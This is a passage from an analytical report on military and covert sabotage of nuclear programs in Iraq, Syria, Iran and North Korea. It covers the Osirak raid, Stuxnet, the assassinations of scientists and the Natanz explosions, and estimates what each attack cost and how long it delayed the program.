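The civil war does not explain why Syria had no new reactor three and a half years after the strike, because the war began only in 2011. But Osirak was scheduled to take six years from contract to completion, so the absence of a Syrian replacement by then does not show that Assad had given up. After 2011 the war probably made rebuilding impossible. Iraq's government had kept control of its nuclear sites throughout its war with Iran, but Assad's government lost much of eastern Syria, including the area around the destroyed reactor, which the Islamic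 State group captured in 2014.

The civil war would probably have stopped Syria's program anyway, which also limits how much delay can be attributed to the raid. The reactor was more dangerous than Osirak, and without the raid it might have run for about three years before the fighting started, perhaps long enough to make plutonium for a bomb or two. But US officials said in 2008 that they had found no plant in Syria for separating plutonium, and without one the reactor could not have led to a weapon.

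### What the raids cost

Aviam Sela, the Israeli officer who planned the 1981 raid, later put its direct cost at about $10 million, according to iHLS's *Destroying the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*. Fuel, ammunition and flying time came to $500,000, training to $2.5 million, and specially developed equipment to between $5 million and $7 million. Israel lost no aircraft. By 1990 it had also spent $90 million protecting state facilities from retaliation. Sela said the $100 million total would be about $1 billion in today's money, but that is much too high, since US consumer prices have risen less than fourfold since 1981.

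The only figure for what Iraq had invested is Hamza's $400 million, and it includes Italian plants that the bombs did not destroy. If rebuilding the reactor alone would have cost half of that:

- replacement ratio, direct costs only = 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05
- replacement ratio, including protection against reprisals = 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5

Destroying Osirak cost far less than building it. Even if Hamza's figure for the reactor's cost were ten times too high, the direct cost of the raid would be no more than half that of the reactor.

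The delay ratio is much less certain. Spread over the five and a half years between the contract and the raid, $400 million comes to about $6 million a month. At that rate, a delay of two months would have brought the ratio below 1. But the raid probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer, and in that case the ratio has no useful value. Using the larger budget of the later 1980s would be misleading, because it would make the raid look more cost-effective only because Iraq reacted by spending more.

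There is no reliable public figure for the cost of the Syrian reactor or of the raid that destroyed it. If the raid cost about as much as the one on Osirak, adjusted for inflation, its direct cost was roughly $23 million. A reactor of that size almost certainly cost more, even if North Korea built it cheaply, so the replacement ratio was probably below 1 again.

These figures include what Israel paid but not the risks it took. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists sanctions, missile fire and all-out war among the possible consequences of such raids. A war with Syria, which borders Israel and had large stocks of missiles, could have cost many times as much as the reactor.

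## The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, 2007 to 2012

In the mid-2000s Israel pressed for an air strike on Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Aanonsen (2025) recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that President George W. Bush could back an Israeli attack or continue with diplomacy that might fail, and that he told his staff he needed a third option. They offered him a covert cyber operation, which the United States and Israel carried out with a malicious program that researchers later named Stuxnet. Neither government has openly acknowledged the operation, but American officials described it to David Sanger of The New York Times, who published their account in 2012.

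Stuxnet probably broke most of the roughly 1,000 centrifuges that Iran had to replace around the end of 2009. The operation cost far more than those machines were worth, and it probably set enrichment back by three months at most.

### What the malware did

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, helped decode Stuxnet in 2010. His *To kill a centrifuge* is the fullest public account of how it worked, and describes two separate attacks on the rotors of Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1. The IR-1 was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on, and its rotors often broke.

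Iran kept the plant running with its own protection system. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest of the cascade so that engineers could replace it. Cutting off several machines at once raised the gas pressure in the others, so Iran had added exhaust valves to release the excess gas.

The earlier version of Stuxnet took over this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop so that operators and automatic alarms would not detect the attack. It then closed the valves at both ends of a cascade, which let gas flow in but not out, and falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors to keep the exhaust valves shut. The rising pressure strained the rotors, and the program ended the attack before they failed all at once. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet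 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version was apparently active by late 2007 and attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, perhaps to avoid suspicion.

In 2009 the attackers switched to targeting the centrifuges' motors. About once a month, the new version of Stuxnet ran one of two sequences. The first was set to speed the rotors up from about 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute during a 15-minute attack. The second, about 27 days later, was set to slow them almost to a stop and then speed them up again, which took 50 minutes. Slowing down and speeding up takes a rotor through certain speeds at which it vibrates strongly, and it can break each time. Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control software during an attack, so the rotor speed shown on a screen would have stayed at the last normal value.

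The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to bring in the first version of Stuxnet on a portable computer or a USB stick. The 2009 version could also copy itself from one Windows computer to another, which gave it more ways into the plant but spread it to hundreds of thousands of machines elsewhere. A Belarusian antivirus company came across it in 2010. Stuxnet's developers had programmed it to delete itself in 2012.

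Langner writes that Iran had received manipulated mechanical and electrical parts before Stuxnet, much as the CIA had planned for Soviet buyers in the 1980s. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, sabotage malware older than Stuxnet that tampered with the results of high-precision calculations.

### Why the attackers chose slow damage

The pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once if it had continued until the uranium gas turned solid. Langner thinks the attackers held back because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He also thinks destroying so many at once would have gained little, because Iran could make IR-1s faster than they broke. Iran was running about 4,000 in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 ready for use. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

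Slow damage could continue for years and make the Iranians doubt their own competence. A participant told Sanger that the failures were meant to make them "feel they were stupid". Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, modeled mathematically how this might work. A government under sanctions compares what its project costs with its chance of success. If machines keep failing for no visible reason, it may conclude that its engineers are not good enough and give up. The effect fades as the government comes to expect sabotage, because it then blames its failures on the enemy. In the extreme case, the attacker no longer gains anything from sabotage but must continue it, because a pause would make the government more confident than ever.

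The model shows that such an attack could work, but it does not show that Stuxnet did. Iran reportedly fired some scientists and shut down large blocks of centrifuges while looking for the fault, but it never gave up enrichment.

The disguise made the pressure attack complicated. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's description of it as "about an order of magnitude more complex and stealthy" than the later attack on rotor speed. The pressure attack also depended on the exact layout of the plant, so Iran's later change to the number of centrifuges in a cascade would have made it useless.

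The attackers' restraint also limited the damage. The 2009 version did not target the protection system, although the attackers already had the code to disable it. The plant could therefore isolate broken machines and keep enriching uranium in the rest.

### What inspectors saw at Natanz

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Natanz regularly and published counts of its cascades, each of which had 164 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used those counts to look for damage. They found it in the second of the plant's three modules, where 12 of the 18 cascades had been enriching uranium in June 2009:

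| Date of count | Enriching | Under vacuum, without uranium | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 28, 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 cascades out of service in January contained 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed.

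Some breakage was normal, and officials close to the agency said that up to 10 percent of IR-1s could fail in a year. In November 2009 Iran had about 5,900 machines in 36 cascades enriching or under vacuum, so it could expect to lose up to 590 a year, or about 150 in three months. If all 1,000 broke between the November and January counts, the failure rate was nearly seven times the normal maximum.

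The attackers clearly targeted the IR-1 centrifuge. After an attack, Stuxnet returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, which a government official had given in 2008 as the IR-1's nominal frequency. The highest speed in the code is almost exactly the speed at which the rotor's aluminum tube would burst. The timing also fits, since Iran's nuclear chief said in November 2010 that a virus had arrived "one year and several months ago". He denied it had done any harm, but a few days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

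The evidence still has gaps. Stuxnet attacked only if it found particular models of frequency converter, the devices that set the motors' speed, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used those models. They also calculated that 15 minutes was too short for the rotors to reach the highest speed, though a lower speed might still have broken them. The module might have contained badly made centrifuges, although that would not explain why they ran for months before failing. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

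Stuxnet is still the most likely cause of most of the centrifuge failures, because Ahmadinejad had no reason to make up a successful attack by an enemy. But the figure of 1,000 centrifuges is an estimate of how many Iran replaced, and some of those would have broken anyway.

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while centrifuges were breaking, and then held steady for months. The cascade counts suggest that output held up because the 11 cascades that went out of service came from the 12 that were under vacuum in November and producing nothing, while the six that were enriching kept running. The first module ran almost normally throughout, perhaps because Iran replaced the broken machines there first.

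The plant produced far less than its design allowed, and during 2010 it used more uranium to make the same amount of product. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enrichment there without saying why.

In February 2011, Albright's group updated its findings and concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped or "even delay[ed]" the buildup of low-enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). An article from the Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

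### How much enrichment Iran lost

Engineers measure the effort needed to raise the share of uranium-235 in separative work units. By the standard formula, it takes about 4,800 units to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, from natural uranium. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent takes only about 1,350 units, because most of the work is in the early stages.

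The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated that about 9,000 IR-1s could turn low-enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb in under two months. That implies about 0.9 separative work units per machine per year.

In June 2009 Iran was enriching in about 30 cascades, counting the first module's 18. From November 2009 to August 2010 it was enriching in 23 or 24. By November 2010 it had put about 1,000 more centrifuges to work, so it went without six cascades for roughly a year:

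- machines not enriching = 6 × 164 = 984
- work lost = 984 × 0.9 × 1 year ≈ 890 units
- share of one bomb, from natural uranium = 890 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.2
- share of one bomb, from low-enriched uranium = 890 ÷ 1,350 ≈ 0.7
- time for 30 cascades to do the same work = 6 × 12 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.4 months

This calculation attributes every idle cascade to Stuxnet and assumes that the idle ones would have worked as well as the rest. Both assumptions increase the estimated loss. It also assumes that Iran would have stayed at 30 cascades, which reduces the estimate because Iran was still installing more.

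### Four estimates of the delay

Published estimates of the delay range from several years to less than zero:

| Estimate | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Several years | Press reports in early 2011 | Later dates that officials gave for an Iranian bomb |
| 18 months to two years | Obama administration officials, as reported by Sanger | Internal assessment, method unpublished |
| Under three months | Rebecca Slayton, for the Belfer Center | Study of the attack's costs and effects |
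| Less than zero | Barzashka | Public claims of damage checked against inspectors' data |

The claim that Stuxnet caused a delay of several years rested on estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. In January 2011 the departing head of the Mossad said that Iran might not have a weapon before 2015. Other officials spoke of technical problems at Natanz, and some journalists concluded that the cyberattack accounted for the entire change in the estimates. Greg Jones, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011), called this "a pleasant self-deception". Earlier estimates had given Iran a year or less, so a new date three to five years away implied a delay of at least two years, which the enrichment data did not support. The new head of Israel's military intelligence soon contradicted the Mossad chief and said Iran could produce bombs within two years.

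Jones, in *Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, estimated that Iran would have needed two to four years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb in 2008 but only two months by June 2011. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* reported in January 2011 that the US government's estimate was longer, at about one year. By either estimate, Iran was closer to having the material after the attack than Jones thought it had been in 2008. Stuxnet could still have caused a delay, since the time might have fallen faster without it. But a delay of several years should have caused a long pause in the growth of the uranium stock, and no such pause occurred.

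The Obama administration's figure is harder to dismiss. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009 but was enriching in fewer than half of them. The AEI Critical Threats Project (2012) reported that 8,808 were enriching in 2012. If Iran had meant to start all its machines soon after installing them, the plant's expansion was about two years late. Attributing that entire delay to Stuxnet would give roughly the administration's figure.

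Nobody has shown that Stuxnet caused the whole delay. The third module had not started before the breakages, the IR-1 had always been unreliable, and sanctions made parts harder to get. Langner thinks Iran was in no hurry to build up its stock. He also estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, but this fits badly with his point that Iran had 5,000 spare centrifuges. If the spares would have limited the harm from losing 4,000 centrifuges at once, they should have limited the harm from losing 1,000 even more.

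Slayton's figure fits the enrichment record best. It is close to the 2.4 months calculated above from the cascade counts, a rough but independent check. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by the Cato Institute, likewise finds "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

Barzashka argues that Iran gained on balance. The attack exposed weaknesses in its plants that it might otherwise have missed, and afterwards it had more centrifuges and a higher level of enrichment. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes her as adding that Iran was advancing while the rest of the world believed it had suffered a setback. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), intelligence agencies objected that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

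Growth after an attack does not show that the attack caused it. Iraq reorganized its weapons work within months of the Osirak raid, and its scientists later linked the two. Iran, by contrast, had already installed most of the centrifuges it was using in 2012 before it knew about Stuxnet. Slayton thinks the attack probably did strengthen Iran's resolve to enrich uranium, but nobody has measured by how much. Barzashka's conclusion that Iran gained from the attack is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a short slowdown.

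These are all delays to enrichment. American officials thought in early 2011 that Iran was unlikely to rush for a weapon that year or the next, so there may have been no bomb schedule to delay. Stuxnet could still reduce the amount of uranium Iran would have had ready if it decided to rush, but that effect was also small, because the stock kept growing.

### What the operation cost

Slayton puts the attackers' spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions, a ratio of around 10. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates, so the true ratio could easily be 3 or 30. In her brief for the Belfer Center, she identifies intelligence as the main expense. The attackers needed spies because computers at Natanz generally did not hold the details of how engineers ran the plant.

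In his thesis, Malone, a US Army officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, put the cost ratio at one to seven in the attackers' favor. He assumed that ten people had worked for four years at ordinary US government salaries. He added their computers and a single centrifuge at $20,000, then 25 percent for secrecy, for a total of $4.7 million. His figure for Iran's defenses agrees with Slayton's, so almost all of their disagreement is about the attackers' costs.

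Malone's estimate of the attackers' costs is much too low. It leaves out spies and includes only one centrifuge, even though the thesis itself reports that the attackers tested the code on working centrifuge systems.

Later reporting put the cost much higher. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a two-year investigation of a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. The newspaper reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited him in 2005 and that he had brought the malware into Natanz in a water pump. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, Michael Hayden, CIA director at the time of the operation, told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop.

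Security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the amount. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found it hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it. The figure might make more sense if it covered the whole campaign, including agents and test equipment, and not just the software. Langner rejected the pump story, saying that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet.

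Even if Stuxnet cost only a few hundred million dollars, it was expensive for sabotage. The 1981 raid on Osirak directly cost about $10 million, or roughly $24 million in 2010 prices, so Stuxnet probably cost at least ten times as much and did less damage. But Stuxnet risked no pilots and was much less likely to start a war, which was why Bush had wanted another option.

The ratio depends heavily on what one divides the cost by:

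| Attack cost divided by | Amount | If the attack cost $250 million | If it cost $1 billion | If it cost $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing 1,000 centrifuges at $20,000 each | $20 million | 12.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Three months of Iran's nuclear spending | $56 million to $206 million | 1.2 to 4.5 | 4.9 to 18 | 10 to 36 |
| Three months of the program's value to each side | $2.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

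The top row shows the replacement ratio. Destroying the centrifuges clearly cost more than building them. The second row shows the delay ratio, using Malone's range of $224 million to $826 million for Iran's yearly nuclear budget. He got this range by scaling American figures and the average share of military budgets that nuclear-armed states spend on nuclear weapons. The range is crude, but the ratio stays above 1 across all of it and would fall below 1 only if the delay were longer. With the Obama administration's figure of two years, a $250 million attack would have cost between 0.15 and 0.6 times what Iran spent over that period.

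The bottom row changes the attack from an apparent loss to good value for money. It uses Slayton's estimate that the United States, Israel and Iran each valued the program at around $10 billion a year, based partly on the revenue that Iran was willing to lose to keep the program and the United States was willing to lose to undermine it. The $10 billion, and the $2.5 billion it implies for a three-month delay, are estimates of the program's value to each country, not of what Iran spent on centrifuges or lost from its treasury.

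The attackers probably did not make Iran waste more money than they spent themselves, which is what dividing by spending tests. The delay may still have been worth what they spent, and dividing by value tests for that. The Allied raids on German heavy water were similar.

The low ratio in the bottom row still assumes that Stuxnet delayed everything the attackers cared about by three months. If they cared mainly about the stock of low-enriched uranium, Stuxnet may not have delayed its growth at all. They may have valued other results, such as keeping Israel from bombing Natanz while diplomacy and sanctions continued, but no one has estimated what those were worth.

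The operation also had drawbacks that these budgets don't include. Slayton writes that it spurred Iran to develop both defensive and offensive cyber operations. Once Stuxnet was public, Iran had reason to suspect sabotage whenever a machine failed. In the model by Vićić and colleagues, such suspicion weakens every later attack of this kind. The sabotage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 was much less subtle.

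### The attack that never reached North Korea

The United States tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear program at about the same time, Reuters reported in May 2015, citing people familiar with the effort. Stuxnet's developers made related malware that would activate if it found Korean-language settings on an infected computer. The attack failed because American agents could not get the malware onto the machines that ran the weapons program.

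Writing software to attack North Korea's centrifuges was probably easier than delivering it. North Korea was thought to use centrifuges from the same Pakistani network as Iran, so the attackers could reuse much of what they knew. But North Korea let in few foreigners and kept almost all of its people off the internet, while Iran did business with foreigners, and its engineers and contractors carried computers and USB sticks in and out of their workplaces.

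Even a successful attack might not have delayed North Korea's nuclear program much. The country had already tested two nuclear devices, in 2006 and 2009, and could make plutonium without centrifuges. It might also have had enrichment plants that the attackers did not know about.

The attack caused no delay, so it has no delay ratio, and nobody has published its cost. It became public only because former officials talked about it five years later. Other failed attempts may have left no public record, which would make cyber sabotage look more reliable than it is.

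## Killings and explosions in Iran and failing missiles in North Korea, 2007 to 2024

While Stuxnet was still active at Natanz, someone began killing Iranian nuclear scientists. The killings paused in 2012. A second wave of attacks in 2020 and 2021 killed the man who had led Iran's weapons research and damaged three sites that made or ran centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, which has said little in public. The attacks slowed Iran's switch to better centrifuges, but its stock of highly enriched uranium kept growing. American officials also claimed to have sabotaged missiles in North Korea and Iran, but it is hard to tell whether sabotage caused the missile failures there.

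### The scientists killed from 2010 to 2012

The first victim may have been Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in January 2007. Iranian accounts attributed his death to gas poisoning, and the private intelligence firm Stratfor blamed the Mossad, but the evidence that he was murdered is weak.

There is no such doubt about the next four deaths, which the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) lists in a timeline of the campaign. In January 2010 a bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Ali Mohammadi, a physics professor in Tehran. That November, attackers killed the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari on his way to work and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi Davani, a specialist in separating isotopes. Gunmen shot the electrical engineer Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. In January 2012 a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a supervisor at Natanz.

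No official on either side seems to have given a figure for the delay. Iran more than doubled the number of centrifuges it was running between 2010 and 2012, so enrichment shows no sign of a delay. Abbasi Davani recovered and was head of the country's Atomic Energy Organization by early 2011.

The killings could have hurt weapons research without affecting enrichment. A former UN inspector said Rezaeinejad had worked on high-voltage switches of the kind that detonate a warhead's explosives, though Iran denied he had any part in the nuclear program. But US intelligence had concluded that Iran stopped its organized weapons work in 2003. If so, the killings could only have removed knowledge that Iran might want later.

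### Research on killing scientists

William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that the benefits of killings were "modest at best". He thought they might delay a program but not stop it, and could provoke retaliation, make a diplomatic settlement less likely and make a secret program harder to inspect.

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which states targeted scientists, according to Millennium Post's *Nuclear scientists have long been targets in covert ops*. In an article on Georgia Tech's website, they conclude that removing experts may delay a program but is unlikely to end it and could make a government want the bomb more. In an earlier talk, described in NDISC's *Targeting the Talent*, Whitlark counted 48 scientists killed.

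These counts cannot show how many months a program was delayed. States pick targets in programs that already worry them, so a program that continues after a killing may have been strong to begin with. Sanctions, faulty equipment and changes of policy also usually affect the same program in the same years.

A better guide is how many people know the work. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* draws on a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that weapon design depends on judgment that experienced people pass on in person and never fully write down. A country could lose that knowledge only if nobody passed it on for a long time. Killing four people in two years does not create such a gap in a country that teaches nuclear engineering at several universities.

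### Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

On November 27, 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. The killers had smuggled the gun into Iran in pieces. Fakhrizadeh was the hardest of Iran's nuclear officials to replace, since Western and Israeli intelligence regarded him as the architect of the weapons program.

The Carnegie Endowment (2020) doubted that the killing was mainly meant to slow the program. That aim would make sense only if Iran had decided to build a bomb and losing one senior official would change the supreme leader's mind or slow the work significantly. Carnegie thought the killers preferred conflict with Iran to a nuclear agreement that left its government in place.

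Within days of the killing, Iran's parliament passed a pending bill to expand the nuclear program. The law called for enrichment to 20 percent, 1,000 advanced IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021, and an end to the additional inspections Iran had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran was enriching to 20 percent by January 4, 2021, and stopped the extra inspections on February 23, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). President Hassan Rouhani's government had opposed the bill, and the killing made it much harder to resist. The bill might have passed anyway, so the killing explains at most part of the speedup.

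### The centrifuge assembly hall, July 2020

Five months earlier, on July 2, an explosion had wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium several times as fast as the old IR-1. According to *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020), the hall was Iran's only site for assembling them in large numbers and could have produced several thousand a year.

Estimates of the delay differed widely. Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman (2020) reported in *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* that Iranian officials admitted to a loss of months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks Iran's program, expected that replacing the hall would take at least a year. In a New York Times report carried by Energy Bulletin, two intelligence officials who knew of an American and Israeli damage assessment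 put the delay at up to two years. K. Campbell's much lower estimate, mentioned earlier, was for the whole nuclear program.

The longer estimates were roughly right about the building. Iran opened a smaller workshop in April 2021, nine months after the explosion. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, estimated from footage that it could assemble a few hundred, perhaps several hundred, centrifuges a year. Iran was building the full replacement in a tunnel under a mountain, and in mid-2022 US officials did not expect it to start operating before 2024.

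The delay to advanced centrifuges is harder to measure. By late May 2022 Iran had installed about 545 IR-6 machines, roughly half of the 1,000 that the law had required by late 2021. Albright and Burkhard attribute this to the loss of the hall. But parliament set the target five months after the explosion, when the loss was already known, so Iran may have missed it partly because it was unrealistic. Iran also seems to have been redesigning the bellows, the flexible joint between the two halves of the IR-6's rotor, which it had long found difficult to make.

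According to the Arms Control Association, the limits in the 2015 deal had also kept Iran from running the hall at full capacity. The sabotage plausibly delayed the mass deployment of advanced centrifuges by about a year, but that is not the same as delaying a bomb by a year.

### The power failure at Natanz, April 2021

On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut the main and backup power to the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The aim was probably to break the centrifuges. David Albright explained in The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* that operators have to slow an IR-1 centrifuge in stages, so a sudden loss of power can make its rotor vibrate until it breaks.

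Unnamed Israeli and American intelligence officials said that Israel was responsible for the blackout and that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021, *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage*). Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that enrichment had not stopped. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, told The Intercept that Iran could recover in about six months if it left the damaged cascades alone and built new ones from better machines.

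#### How long the outage lasted

Inspectors counted the cascades that were enriching uranium at the plant. The March figures come from Crisis Group, the May and August figures from the IAEA, and the November figures from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021).

| Date of count | IR-1 cascades | IR-2m cascades | IR-4 cascades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
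| March 31, 2021 | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| May 24, 2021 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| August 25, 2021 | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| Mid-November 2021 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The plant was therefore back to its old number of cascades within four and a half months, half as long as the officials had claimed. It may have recovered sooner, since the inspectors published no count between May and August.

Iran recovered quickly because it had spare centrifuges. It had about 13,000 IR-1s in storage, most of them removed under the 2015 deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The truth about the Natanz explosion impact revealed*. Ten days after the explosion, inspectors found 1,044 IR-2m and 348 IR-4 centrifuges installed, Murphy reported for Reuters. Only 696 IR-2m and 174 IR-4 centrifuges had been in use on March 31.

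#### How many machines Iran lost

In June the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) concluded that the attack appeared to have destroyed half of the IR-1 and IR-2m cascades. At about 169 machines in an IR-1 cascade and 174 in an IR-2m cascade, that comes to:

- IR-1 = 15 × 169 ≈ 2,500
- IR-2m = 3 × 174 ≈ 500
- total ≈ 3,000

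This is an upper estimate. The institute inferred the losses from which cascades were idle in May, but metal dust from a few broken rotors can get into the pipes and disable a whole cascade. Some of the idle IR-2m cascades may also have been new ones that had never run. Alireza Zakani, an Iranian member of parliament, did say the attack had destroyed "thousands of centrifuges". Inspectors could have checked the losses by counting the spares Iran took out of storage, but Iran had withheld the camera recordings since February.

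At $20,000 each, the price used earlier in discussing Stuxnet, 2,500 IR-1s would cost $50 million. Nobody has published the cost of the attack. Zakani said that the attackers had hidden 300 pounds of explosives in equipment sent abroad for repair, which suggests that they spent little on materials and much more on intelligence. The replacement ratio could easily have been below 1 if Iran had needed to build new machines. Iran already owned the spares, so it probably spent much less than $50 million.

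#### How much production Iran lost

From February 16 to May 21, the plant made about 227 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 percent. The explosion came 54 days into that period, with 40 days left. The institute estimated that output fell by at least half, so the limits are half and zero:

- earlier rate, if output halved = 227 ÷ (54 + 20) ≈ 3.1 kilograms a day
- earlier rate, if output stopped = 227 ÷ 54 ≈ 4.2 kilograms a day
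- production lost by May 21 = 20 to 40 days' worth

Albright and colleagues calculate that the plant averaged 4.9 kilograms a day that autumn, more than either estimate of the earlier rate. It had also produced quickly over the summer, but partly by using up uranium that Iran had already enriched to 2 percent.

The lost weeks did not hold up enrichment to higher levels, which Iran did elsewhere, at Fordow and in a separate pilot plant at Natanz. Those plants started from uranium enriched up to 5 percent, and that spring they used about 5 kilograms of it a day between them. Iran had 1,773 kilograms in stock in May, enough for about a year. In the formula from the start of the report, the outage was at most 4.5 months and the slack about 12:

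program delay = max(0, 4.5 − 12) = 0, before counting any reaction.

The attack temporarily lengthened breakout time, because Iran would also have used the Natanz cascades in a rush for a bomb. The institute estimated in June that breakout would take at least 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 months without the explosion. It described the difference as one month, but its figures give about two and a half weeks.

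After the blast at Natanz, staff searched the plant for surveillance devices and rechecked workers' backgrounds, which slowed enrichment, according to The Times of Israel's *Post-blast security measures at Natanz slowing down enrichment* (2021).

#### The move to 60 percent

On April 13, two days after the explosion, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, three times its previous highest level. It began on April 17 in the pilot plant. It had 2.4 kilograms of this uranium by May 22, 10 kilograms by the end of August, and 17.7 kilograms by early November.

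Uranium at 60 percent is much closer to weapons grade than the number suggests. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran would need about 40 kilograms of it to make the 25 kilograms at 90 percent needed for one bomb. By the standard formula:

- work to make 40 kilograms at 60 percent from natural uranium ≈ 5,000 separative work units
- further work to turn it into 25 kilograms at 90 percent ≈ 70 units

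Almost 99 percent of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 60 percent. Albright and colleagues estimate that the pilot plant's IR-6 cascade produces about 870 separative work units a year, so it could do the rest alone in about a month, excluding setup time.

An Iranian official presented the decision as a response to the attack. Iran also had other motives, since talks on restoring the nuclear deal had begun in Vienna on April 6 and a higher enrichment level gave it something to bargain with. It already had the cascades and the experience of enriching to 20 percent, so it could have taken this step without being provoked. But Iran announced the decision so soon after the attack that the attack very probably determined the timing. The attack also gave Iran's leaders a justification for the move at home and abroad.

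By November, Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could break out in as little as three weeks by using its stocks of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. That was shorter than the 1.75 months estimated for an undamaged Natanz in the spring. Some of the change came from 20 percent enrichment at Fordow, which had started before the explosion. The attack added about two and a half weeks to Iran's breakout time for a few months, but it probably also sped up production of the material that permanently shortened that time.

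### The Karaj workshop, June 2021

On June 23, 2021, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. Production resumed two months later, in late August. *Iran Resumes Production Of Advanced Nuclear Program Parts, Diplomats Say* (Norman, 2021) cites Western diplomats who said that the workshop had made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November and that Iran had installed those centrifuges at Fordow.

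The attack hurt the inspectors more than it hurt Iran. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras from the workshop afterward, and when inspectors saw them in September, one was in pieces and its recording was missing. Iran refused three times that autumn to let them install new ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Nobody outside Iran could then say how many centrifuges it was making or whether it was sending some to a secret plant.

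Rouhi had predicted this a year before. After the July 2020 explosion, a member of Iran's parliament accused the inspectors of spying, and Rouhi warned that more sabotage would strengthen the case for shutting them out. Iran had already cut back the inspectors' access in February 2021, so the attack on Karaj widened an existing gap.

### Whether the attacks show up in the totals

The table below shows the attacks alongside Iran's total stock of enriched uranium, its stock at 60 percent, and the number of advanced centrifuges in the main Natanz plant and Fordow. The figures come from the agency's quarterly reports and the institute's analyses of them.

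| Date of count | Attack since the previous count | Total stock (kg) | At 60 percent (kg) | Advanced centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
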